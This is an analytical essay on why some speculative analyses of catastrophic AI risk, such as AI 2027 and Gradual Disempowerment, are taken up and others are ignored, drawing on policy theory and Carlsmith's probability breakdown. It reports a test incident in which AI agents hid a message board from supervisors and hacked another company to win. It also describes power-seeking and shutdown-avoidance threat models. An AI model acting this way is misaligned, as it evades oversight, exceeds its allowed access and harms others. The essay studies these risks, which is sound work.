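# Why some speculative AI risk analyses are taken up and others ignored

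## What the analyses are and what counts as uptake

Since the 2000s, philosophers, computer scientists, forecasters and bloggers have produced a small body of writing arguing that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, or leave people permanently without a say in their own future. They wrote most of it before any machine could do what they described, so they had to reason from concepts, analogies and trends. Some of these documents shaped research programmes, company policies and government discussions. Others were just as ambitious but found few readers and had no identifiable effect, and it isn't obvious that their arguments were worse.

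Two documents from 2025 show how much uptake can differ. The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published that April and describes a race to build superhuman AI, with one ending in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. JD Vance, the US vice president, seems to have read it within weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) states that he did, while the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says more cautiously that he "appeared to reference" it. Vance never gave a title. *AI #117*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the exchange, in which Vance tells the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper of "the guy that you had on". That same month, Douthat had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's first-named author, at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), so it is fairly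 safe to infer that Vance meant *AI 2027*.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the second document, came out three months before the first. It argued that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states without any AI takeover, simply because machines come to do the work that once made people necessary. About twenty-one months later, in October 2026, CBS News still presented the idea as new to its audience, under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. A headline is a journalist's guess about what readers know, not a survey. Two documents also can't establish a cause, but they do show the difference in uptake that needs explaining.

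### What makes an analysis speculative

Here, a "speculative AI risk analysis" means a document that argues from concepts, analogy or extrapolation that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, before direct evidence exists. Most examples mix the three kinds of reasoning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, works mainly from concepts, but he also discusses the popular analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. He calls the analogy suggestive but "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on them. *AI 2027* relies heavily on extrapolating trends, and also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

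"Speculative" describes the evidence here, though critics often mean it as something like an insult. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they end up resembling religious arguments. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the arguments sci-fi that helps the companies recruit. Khlaaf's objection is the more serious one, but it is only partly right. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 for his argument because many of his readers should live to see its claims confirmed or falsified, and anyone can check a dated scenario against what happens. Such claims can be tested, though the result may come too late to be useful.

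Three kinds of document are easy to confuse with these analyses. The first, the empirical demonstration, records something that a system actually did. In 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing experimental AI agents on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the prize is a hidden code. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* recounts that the agents set up a message board without their supervisors' knowledge, got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that might help them beat the tests. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, holds that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and did not aim at taking over completely. Establishing that the hack happened requires no analogy, but drawing conclusions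 about a takeover from it still requires extrapolation, though less than before and from better evidence. The difference between speculation and evidence is therefore one of degree, and where the line falls changes over the years. A document counts as speculative if it was written without direct evidence, whatever has happened since.

A forecast of capabilities is a prediction of what machines will be able to do and when. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made one in 2025. In remarks quoted by thezvi, she said that officials drawing up the EU's budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Her statement describes no catastrophe. *AI 2027* also includes a capabilities forecast. Its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, was 2027.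 The danger, however, comes from the story they built on that forecast.

A policy proposal sets out what somebody should do. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published one called Plan A in July 2026, which would delay superintelligence to 2040 and depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the earlier scenario, states that Plan A is a wish list and not another prediction. An analysis that ends with recommendations, as many do, still counts as an analysis if its case for the danger would stand without them.

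### The ideas the cases take for granted

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on AI, gave CBS News the example of a system that is told to cut atmospheric carbon dioxide and works out that the best way is to get rid of people. The danger in this example comes from a badly specified goal and enough ability to act on it, rather than from any hatred of people.

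A bad goal becomes a large danger when the system pursuing it seeks power. Money, computers and protection from being switched off help with nearly any plan, so a capable system could have reason to seek them whatever its ultimate goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would be working against the people trying to stop it.

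The main danger in most of the analyses is loss of control, which they describe in two different ways. In the older version, AI systems seize power abruptly. In the newer one, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it, smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event causes it to collapse. This process involves many systems, and none of it is intentional.

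The gradual version is an example of structural risk, which arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single accident or culprit. CBS News illustrates it with a hammer manufacturer who wants to keep his workers, whose families he has known for years. But his competitor buys robots and customers want cheap hammers, so he has to buy robots too or close. The robots all work as intended, so a safety engineer would find no fault.

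A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do; the capture-the-flag exercise was one. A safety framework is a frontier lab's published policy that ties safeguards to levels of capability. For instance, it may require tighter security for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A good evaluation is usually based on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about. Threat models are harder to write than one might expect. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI, later conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

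### Four levels of uptake

Uptake is the use of an analysis by people other than its authors. It includes hostile use, so someone who spends a month on a rebuttal has taken the analysis up.

The lowest level of uptake is attention, which means people read, report or discuss the analysis. Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is an unusually valuable example, because one powerful reader may matter more than a million readers without power.

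In research, uptake means that others build on an analysis, test it, or criticize it in detail. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, showing which parts of his argument its evidence bears on. This is about as clear an example of research uptake as there is. A citation alone is weaker evidence of uptake, because authors cite many works they have barely used.

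An idea has become a written commitment once it appears in a company policy, a law or another official document. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The promise reflects a worry that a race would leave no time for precautions. People had made that argument in writing for years, though how much any one document contributed is guesswork. Commitments can also weaken. According to reporting that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI's operating agreement put the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and in 2025 the company was proposing a new structure whose directors would have to balance its public mission against shareholders' interests.

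The highest level of uptake is a changed decision, meaning that an actor does something it would not otherwise have done. Claims at this level deserve the most suspicion. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 to protest what he saw as reckless development, CBS News reports, two years before the Hugging Face hack gave anyone a concrete incident to object to. The evidence for his reasons is his own account of them. Changed decisions are much harder to establish for companies and governments, because organisations rarely record what they would have done without the analysis.

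The levels of uptake don't have to follow in order from readers to researchers to policy to action, because each depends on different people giving up different things. Reading takes an evening. Research requires a problem that somebody can make progress on and publish about. A commitment requires an institution with the authority to make one, and a changed decision usually requires someone to forgo money, speed or advantage. A document can therefore do very well on one level and fail completely on another. After Vance said he had read the paper, Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The paper had reached about as senior a reader as it could, but the exchange gives no sign that it altered a decision.

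*Gradual Disempowerment* has nearly the opposite profile. Television viewers may not have heard of it, but researchers had taken it up well before any television coverage. Kulveit and colleagues published a version at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2025. *Dimensional Characterization* turned an account of gradual disempowerment into a flowchart of how the harm would unfold, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiqued the paper's mechanisms. The paper would count as a failure if uptake were measured only by press coverage, but as a success if it were measured only by academic responses.

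### The cases

Later sections compare about ten documents, including the three already introduced. Among the others, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the takeover argument to a wide readership. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, recast worries about AI accidents as machine learning problems. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* is an early description of gradual loss of control, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, covers how training might produce a system with goals of its own. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* discusses AI alongside other threats to humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts superintelligence within the decade and treats it as a matter of national security. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence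 would kill everyone.

| Analysis | Date | Authors | Length | Probability of AI catastrophe | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | Academic philosopher | Book | No overall figure | Researchers and their funders |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Company and university researchers | Paper | None | Machine learning researchers |
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like* | 2019 | Company researcher | Blog post | None | Nobody in particular |
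| Hubinger and colleagues | 2019 | Mostly nonprofit and university researchers | Long paper | None | AI safety researchers |
| Ord | 2020 | Academic philosopher | Book, partly on AI | 1 in 10 within a century | Governments and the public |
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Researcher at a grant-making foundation | Report of about 50 pages | About 5% by 2070; above 10% in a 2022 update | Nobody; sets interventions aside |
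| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Former company researcher | Book-length essay series | No overall figure | The US government |
| Kulveit and colleagues | January 2025 | University and nonprofit researchers | Paper | No overall figure | Researchers and policymakers at large |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Forecasters, one formerly at OpenAI, and a blogger | Long web scenario | None; gives a most likely year for AGI | Nobody; disclaims any recommendation |
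| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Nonprofit researchers | Book | No figure, but close to certain if anyone builds it | Governments, by treaty |

People still discuss every document on this list, and an analysis that nobody read would never have made it on. The comparison can therefore distinguish kinds and degrees of uptake much better than it can distinguish uptake from being ignored.

There are seven candidate explanations for the differences.

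1. Readers take a danger more seriously when the author puts a probability on it.
2. Researchers pick up an argument when they can turn it into something to measure or test, a step known as operationalisation.
3. People in power listen to authors with credentials or inside experience, and the argument itself comes second.
4. Timing decides the matter, because an analysis travels when it arrives near an attention shock, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or during a policy window, when a recognised problem, an available solution and political willingness briefly coincide.
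5. A vivid story or a memorable phrase at a manageable length gets further than a careful treatise.
6. Companies adopt the analyses that fit the research they already do and the products they already sell.
7. An analysis leads to action when one organisation acting alone could reduce the risk, a property called single-actor actionability.

The two opening analyses differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations is right. *AI 2027* had a former OpenAI researcher as first author, a popular blogger to rewrite the prose, a year in its title and a single fictional company at the centre of its plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* was an academic paper about pressures running through whole societies, and it said outright that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping them. Vance's attention fits the third, fifth and seventh explanations about equally well.

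## What theories of research use and policy-making predict

Distinguishing the seven explanations requires predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Social scientists have spent decades developing theories about why governments use some research and ignore the rest, how problems get onto political agendas, and why people adopt some new practices faster than others. These theories weren't developed with AI in mind, but each emphasizes a different feature of successful ideas, so each predicts that different analyses will be taken up.

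### What it means to use research

In "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization" (1979), the American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, which later writers usually reduce to three. Instrumental use means acting directly on a finding, as when a lab reads that a test catches a certain fault and starts running that test. Conceptual use happens more slowly, as research changes how people understand a problem, and they may never trace the change to a document. In symbolic use, research doesn't change the decision. People cite it to justify a position they already hold, or point to research under way as a reason for doing nothing yet.

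Weiss thought the slow, conceptual kind of research use was probably the most common in government. If the same is true of AI risk, an influential analysis should mostly contribute vocabulary, which should spread well before the analysis changes any decisions. The pattern would not hold for AI risk if historians could trace most changed decisions to particular documents that the decision-makers had just read. Her categories also give a reason to trust written commitments less. A company may put a concern about racing into its charter because the argument persuaded its founders or because the sentence attracts staff and donors. The wording would be the same in both cases, so outsiders can tell which it was only once keeping the promise goes against the company's interests.

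Nathan Caplan's two-communities theory, also from 1979, holds that research goes unused because researchers and officials belong to separate cultures with different languages, timetables and rewards. Newman (2014), in *Revisiting The 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation*, checked this against a survey of 2,084 Australian public servants and rejected it as a general description. Those who said they used academic research were more likely to have postgraduate degrees and to have worked in universities. The survey relied on self-reports, and the correlation can't show that a university background causes officials to use research, but it suggests that research reaches government through people with experience of both communities.

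Caplan's gap should be narrow at a frontier lab, where many of the people who would act on an analysis have the same training as its author. Christiano wrote *What Failure Looks Like* while working at one. The gap should be wider in government, so analyses should reach lab research sooner than they reach ministries, and inside government they should pass through officials with research experience. Vance doesn't fit that last prediction neatly. He is a lawyer by training, and his remark to Douthat hints that a journalist brought *AI 2027* to his attention, though he didn't explain how he came across it.

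Much of the evidence on research use comes from asking people what hinders it. Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*, searched eleven databases for work from July 2000 to September 2012 and narrowed 6,879 records to 145 studies. They counted how many studies named each factor. The most common barriers were poor access to research (63 studies), findings that were unclear, irrelevant or unreliable (54), and bad timing or lack of opportunity (42). The most common facilitators were access to research (65), collaboration (49), and clear, relevant, reliable findings (46). Only 19 studies discussed the importance of the findings, which gives little support to the expectation that the size of a danger is enough to get an analysis used in policy.

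However, Oliver and colleagues only counted mentions of each factor and gave the factors no weights. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported what people perceived, while 14 had documentary proof and 11 observed evidence in use. Researchers wrote nearly all of the studies, and often outnumbered policymakers in the studies that questioned both. Academics are not neutral on whether officials would use more research if they could get hold of it. The review is therefore weak evidence about what affects policy decisions, though it is decent evidence about what people in the field believe.

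### Windows and accidents

The political scientist John Kingdon saw government as less orderly. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people look for problems that fit the solutions they already have. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains Kingdon's three streams, which mostly run independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet, often after a crisis. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest a lot of time and resources in a change, then present their favourite proposal as a solution to the problem that has people's attention.

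Kingdon's theory predicts that a shock will turn an AI risk analysis into a written commitment only if somebody already has a workable proposal to go with it. Without one, the analysis should get only attention. The theory would be wrong about AI if organisations adopted ideas just as readily in quiet years. OpenAI's charter is a small piece of evidence that they do, because the company wrote down its worry about racing in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT gave the general public a reason to think about it.

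Later scholars noticed that many issues reach the agenda but go no further. Signé reports that Herweg and colleagues responded by dividing Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which factors such as veto powers and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes. The division matches the levels of uptake fairly well. When Vance read a scenario about an AI race and then doubted that America could pause, the agenda window was perhaps partly open, but the decision window was closed.

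Kingdon's framework is hard to falsify. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it and 334 that applied it. They repeat an earlier review's complaint that its users use the same terms but define them differently. If an analyst can infer from any successful policy that a window must have been open, the theory can never be proved wrong. A fair test on AI would date the windows beforehand from a separate record, such as news coverage or the number of legislative hearings.

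Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, the political science term for events that are supposed to open policy windows. According to Signé's summary, Birkland found in 1998 that these events don't open windows automatically. Their effect depends on whether the public already cares about the area, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. The release of ChatGPT and the AI agent incidents of 2026 are candidates. Gradual disempowerment is very unlikely to produce a focusing event, because when robots replace workers at a hammer factory, there is no date on which something went wrong. Birkland's conditions therefore imply that an incident like the Hugging Face hack should draw readers and funders to analyses of AI takeover but leave interest in structural analyses about the same. If both kinds of analysis gained equally, that would be evidence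 against his account.

Oliver and colleagues found only one study that identified external events as a help. Their review is a limited test of Birkland's claim about focusing events, because it covered how policymakers use evidence, and a focusing event has most of its effect earlier, when an issue is still competing for attention.

### Experts who agree with each other

Peter Haas, a scholar of international environmental politics, emphasised the people who promote an idea. He defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging claims, and a policy goal. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives the example of the nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. If Haas's theory applies to AI, analyses that such a network circulates should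 tend to be taken up even when no major event has drawn attention to the issue, while equally good arguments from outsiders should tend to be ignored.

Networks of experts don't always win, of course. Mai'a Cross, a later scholar of these communities, identified five conditions under which they tend to be persuasive, and Belfield applied them to AI:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
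2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
3. The field has "policy field coherence": people respect the available numbers, the issue concerns technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts work on an early or technocratic phase of the process.
5. They are credible, and more cohesive and certain than their rivals.

Belfield judged that all five favoured the AI community, by which he meant researchers, engineers, campaigners and others working on AI, mostly in the US and Europe. His evidence was the community's successes between 2013 and 2019. For example, more than 8,000 people signed a 2015 letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and a 52-member expert group was shaping what the European Commission planned to regulate. The grades are his own judgement, and he belonged to the community he was grading. He started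 from its successes and did not compare it with experts who had failed.

In Belfield's least successful case, campaigners against autonomous weapons got the issue onto the international agenda but did not get a ban. He thought a lack of data on humanitarian harm would keep limiting them until somebody deployed the weapons. Speculative AI risk analyses lack such data by definition. Cross's third condition thus implies that work on biased software, for which there is plenty of quantitative data, should reach official documents more easily than work on catastrophe. If work on catastrophe reached them first, the condition would matter less than Cross thought.

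Cohesion is the other weakness. Belfield's community united around a demand that companies and governments take AI's effects seriously, which suited people worried about discrimination as well as people worried about extinction. Arguments about catastrophe divide these groups, as Khlaaf's comparison with religion shows. Cross's fifth condition implies that an analysis is more likely to be taken up if it makes only claims that most of the field accepts, roughly as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did when it described worries about accidents in the language of machine learning. Evidence that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* produced more commitments than *Concrete Problems* did would count against the theory.

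Writing in 2003 about science for sustainable development, David Cash and colleagues identified three qualities that make expert knowledge usable: salience, credibility and legitimacy. Knowledge is salient if it bears on a decision someone faces, credible if its evidence and arguments hold up technically, and legitimate if the people affected regard the process behind it as fair and unbiased. They warned that improving one quality often damages another. A lab employee, for example, can write something salient because they know which decisions the lab faces, but outsiders will wonder about their motive. Guerrero-Saade questioned legitimacy when he called the arguments sci-fi that helps companies recruit. Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims was about credibility.

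This account predicts that an analysis that does very badly on any one quality will stall, however well it does on the others. A clear counterexample would be a law based on an idea that most of the affected public thought served the labs' interests.

### Properties of the idea itself

The sociologist Everett Rogers studied why some innovations spread faster than others. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) led to a list of five attributes that affect how fast people adopt an innovation, each as the potential adopter perceives it. Relative advantage is the improvement over current practice. Compatibility is the fit with the adopter's values, habits and needs. Complexity slows adoption. Trialability is how easily someone can try the innovation on a small scale, and observability is how easily other people can see the results. The practice that follows from an AI risk analysis is usually an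 innovation in this sense, though the analysis itself isn't.

Suppose one analysis leads to a proposal to test whether a model tries to get around its supervisors, and another leads to a proposal to reform the incentives that make labs cut corners. Mengesha (2026) proposes a concrete version of the second in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry stating what they would do in particular emergencies. Companies might also post bonds or take out insurance, which they would forfeit if one of those emergencies occurred and they failed to act. The table scores both proposals from a frontier lab's point of view, on a scale from 0 (discourages adoption) to 2 (encourages it).

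| Attribute | Proposed model evaluation | Score | Proposed bonds and registry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | The lab learns about its own model, at some cost in staff time | 1 | The lab risks its own money and the benefit goes mostly to others | 0 |
| Compatibility | Labs already test models and tie safeguards to the results | 2 | Public triggers limit managers' discretion | 0 |
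| Complexity | Hard to design well, but one team can understand it | 1 | Needs a public authority, an agreed set of scenarios and calibrated thresholds | 0 |
| Trialability | One team can try it on one model and drop it | 2 | A lab can rehearse the plans, but the bonds need an outside enforcer | 1 |
| Observability | Produces a result that others can inspect | 2 | Success is a disaster that doesn't happen | 0 |
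| Total | | 8 | | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements, but someone else could change several of them by a point without closing the gap. Rogers's attributes predict that labs will adopt the evaluation long before the bonds, regardless of who wrote the two analyses or when. A lab that volunteered for the bonds while neglecting easy evaluations would be hard to explain with his theory. This is a real test only if someone records the scores before labs adopt either one, because people who have already adopted a practice tend to remember it as simple and obviously worthwhile.

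The gap also depends on who is adopting. Legislators already know bonds from mining and compulsory insurance from nuclear power, so the reform would score higher on compatibility for them. Because the benefits go to the whole public, a government has a reason to act, while a company has a reason to let somebody else pay. None of the five attributes measures how much danger either proposal would remove.

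### Do theories of government fit a handful of companies?

Most of this research is about public bodies rather than frontier AI labs. Oliver and colleagues included only studies of decisions by state organisations, and the great majority of those studies were about health. DeLeo and colleagues found that about two thirds of the applications of Kingdon's framework were in health, governance and the environment. They put technology in a leftover category that also included agriculture and emergency services. Frontier labs are private, few in number and fast-moving, and each of these differences makes a different part of the theories harder to apply.

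Although a private company has no voters, its employees can put pressure on it because they can leave. Google's role in Project Maven, a US military AI programme, became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes much of the AI community's success to its bargaining power, since companies were competing for a limited supply of researchers. Kingdon, Haas and Rogers give this kind of pressure only a small role. Google's decision also came about three months after its involvement became public, which left little time for specialists to develop a proposal and wait for a policy window.

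Small samples are a particular problem for Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. Individual farmers' quirks average out across hundreds of farms, but one research director's enthusiasm can easily be mistaken for a general pattern when there are only half a dozen labs.

The labs' political activity also undermines Kingdon's assumption that the streams are independent. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé reports, describe large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, present their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. If Khanal and colleagues are right, the companies partly determine when policy windows open. A window that opens when it suits a company is better evidence for the sixth explanation, fit with company research and products, than for the fourth.

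At least one study, Schiff (2024), again as Signé reports it, tested whether public attention to AI on social media shapes what Congress attends to. It did for the economic side of AI, but not for the ethical side. The study was not about catastrophe, so it is only a guess that an analysis like *Gradual Disempowerment*, which begins with people losing their economic role, may be more likely to get Congress's attention than Birkland's conditions suggest.

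Kingdon's and Birkland's theories are probably more reliable for legislatures than for labs. Haas's and Rogers's theories should apply better to labs, because labs also have professional networks and prefer things that are easy to try. This is an inference from how the theories work, and nobody has measured it.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories are partly compatible. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) point out that Kingdon's framework leaves unclear who acts in the streams, and an epistemic community is an obvious candidate for the people in the policy stream. But the theories disagree about how changing one thing about a document would affect its reception. If the same authors had published it two years earlier, Kingdon would expect a different reception, while Haas and Rogers would expect much the same one. If an unknown outsider had written it, Haas would expect it to fail. If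 it had recommended an inexpensive test instead of a new economic order, Rogers would expect labs to pick it up, even if the names and date stayed the same.

None of these theories explains the reception of the two 2025 documents especially well. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI 2027* came out little more than two months apart, so timing probably explains little of the difference in their political reception. Both came out of the AI safety research world, though Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI gives Haas's theory one way to distinguish them. Neither offered a practice that a lab could try the following week, so Rogers's theory has almost no application here. The most visible difference is that *AI 2027* was a story, and the three theories barely cover that. In Oliver and colleagues' review, however, participants in 26 studies named the format of research findings as a help, and participants in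 18 named it as a barrier.

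## Whether stating a probability helps

Unclear findings were among the most common barriers in the review by Oliver and colleagues, and stating a probability is one way for an author to be clear. Two readers can agree that AI poses "a serious risk" and still expect completely different futures, because people vary a lot in how they interpret words such as "likely", as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues point out in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). "A 5% chance by 2070" is harder to misread. A journalist can quote it easily, a rival can compare it with another figure, and a critic can object that it is ten times too high. Justifying a figure can also help the author, who has to work out what would need to happen first and how likely each step is.

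### Six guesses multiplied together

Carlsmith did this more openly than almost anyone. He imagines AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, business strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He splits the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

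| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
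| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.

The breakdown makes disagreements easy to locate. A reader who expects capable AI sooner can change the first figure to 90%, which brings the total to about 7%. One who thinks engineers will probably solve the technical problem can instead halve the third figure, which brings the total below 3%. Neither has to reject the whole argument. Carlsmith writes that he gave numbers mostly because they communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" would, and make disagreement more productive.

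He also tells readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

In May 2022, thirteen months after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. The note doesn't include new figures for the six premises. Raising both of the 40% premises to 57% would double the total, but so would many other changes. Readers can use the breakdown to see where they disagree with his 2021 estimate, but they can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about by 2022.

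### What the 5% contributed

It is hard to tell how much the 5% estimate affected the report's reception, because we can't test how the report would have been received without it. The best evidence is what other researchers reused. The table of Carlsmith's premises in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* leaves out his probabilities, so the structure of the argument was useful there without the 5%. But Carlsmith might never have written such separable premises if he hadn't planned to multiply their probabilities.

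Of the ten documents in the earlier table, only Carlsmith's report and Ord's book give an overall probability of AI catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives none. *AI 2027* gives a most likely year for AGI but no probability of catastrophe, and it reached the vice president. So an analysis can get attention and research uptake without a probability. This comparison doesn't rule out that a probability helps, because all ten documents found readers and they differ in many other ways.

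### When the average misleads

Carlsmith lists several problems with multiplying guesses. One is that people may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so an argument with more premises will tend to produce a lower probability. To check this, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had chosen the new figures to be consistent with the old ones, and he admits that this probably doesn't do much to remove the bias.

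A different objection concerns what the final figure means when the inputs are themselves very uncertain. Suppose that each of the two 40% premises hides a split. There is an even chance that, with better information, an expert would put it at 10%, and an even chance that they would put it at 70%. The average is still 40%. If the two splits are independent, the overall risk comes out as follows:

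- one time in four, both premises are low and the risk is 0.3%;
- two times in four, one is low and one is high, and the risk is 2.2%;
- one time in four, both are high and the risk is 15.7%.

The mean is still 5.1%, but three times out of four the answer is 2.2% or less. Someone who hears "5%" will probably picture a smallish risk that everyone should worry about a little. In this example, the risk is either very small or alarmingly large, and the useful thing is to find out which.

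The splits may not be independent, either. If one fact, such as how well engineers can control what an AI system wants, settles both premises, then the risk is 0.3% half the time and 15.7% the other half, and the mean rises to 8%. Multiplying 40% by 40% would then be a mistake, because anyone who learned that the third premise was true should suspect that they were in the high-risk half and raise their probability for the fifth above 60%. Carlsmith worries about this too, because he thinks people find it hard to properly imagine that the earlier premises have already come true.

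The mean is still the right figure for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, provided that the benefit grows in proportion to the risk. But it is a poor description of what the author believes, and people quote it as one.

### Numbers and words in experiments

Officials have long worried that percentages make shaky judgements look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, mostly serving officers around the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

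In the first experiment, people read about a proposed action, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by ISIS. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, while the other read that there was a 65% chance. Each group also read about the raid's other risks in its own format, words or percentages. Everyone then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

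Percentages did not make people keener to act, which they should have done if they created an illusion of rigour. Among the online participants, support was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. Among the 199 officials at the second college, who read only one version of the hostage scenario, support was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, and willingness to wait was almost a point higher with percentages. Among the 208 officials at the first college, who read three scenarios, the overall difference in support was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence for an effect on officials therefore comes mostly from one group and one scenario.

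The implication for AI is unclear, because the risky option in the experiment was always to act. Releasing a powerful new model and forcing a company to stop are both actions, so a minister who reads "5%" might become more hesitant about either one.

The second experiment was about the people who produce the estimates. Participants estimated the probability of 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a fixed list of seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues scored them by the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. The officials who used percentages did 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the online participants did 11% worse. Other ways of translating the phrases into numbers reduced the difference, in one case to 6% and 4%, but didn't remove it. People did worse with percentages because they were overconfident and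 gave estimates closer to 0 and 100. The difference disappeared among the better half of the participants.

The overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Carlsmith shows little sign of overconfidence anyway, since five of his six factors lie between 40% and 80%.

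Readers may also trust an author less for admitting how unsure they are. Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, using news-style texts about subjects such as UK unemployment, migration, and the number of tigers in India. Some people saw only a figure. Others also saw a range around it, or a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Over the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and made practically no difference to trust in the people behind it. The sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21.

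They then repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" next to the 3.9% rate noticed the extra uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, which had similar results for COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

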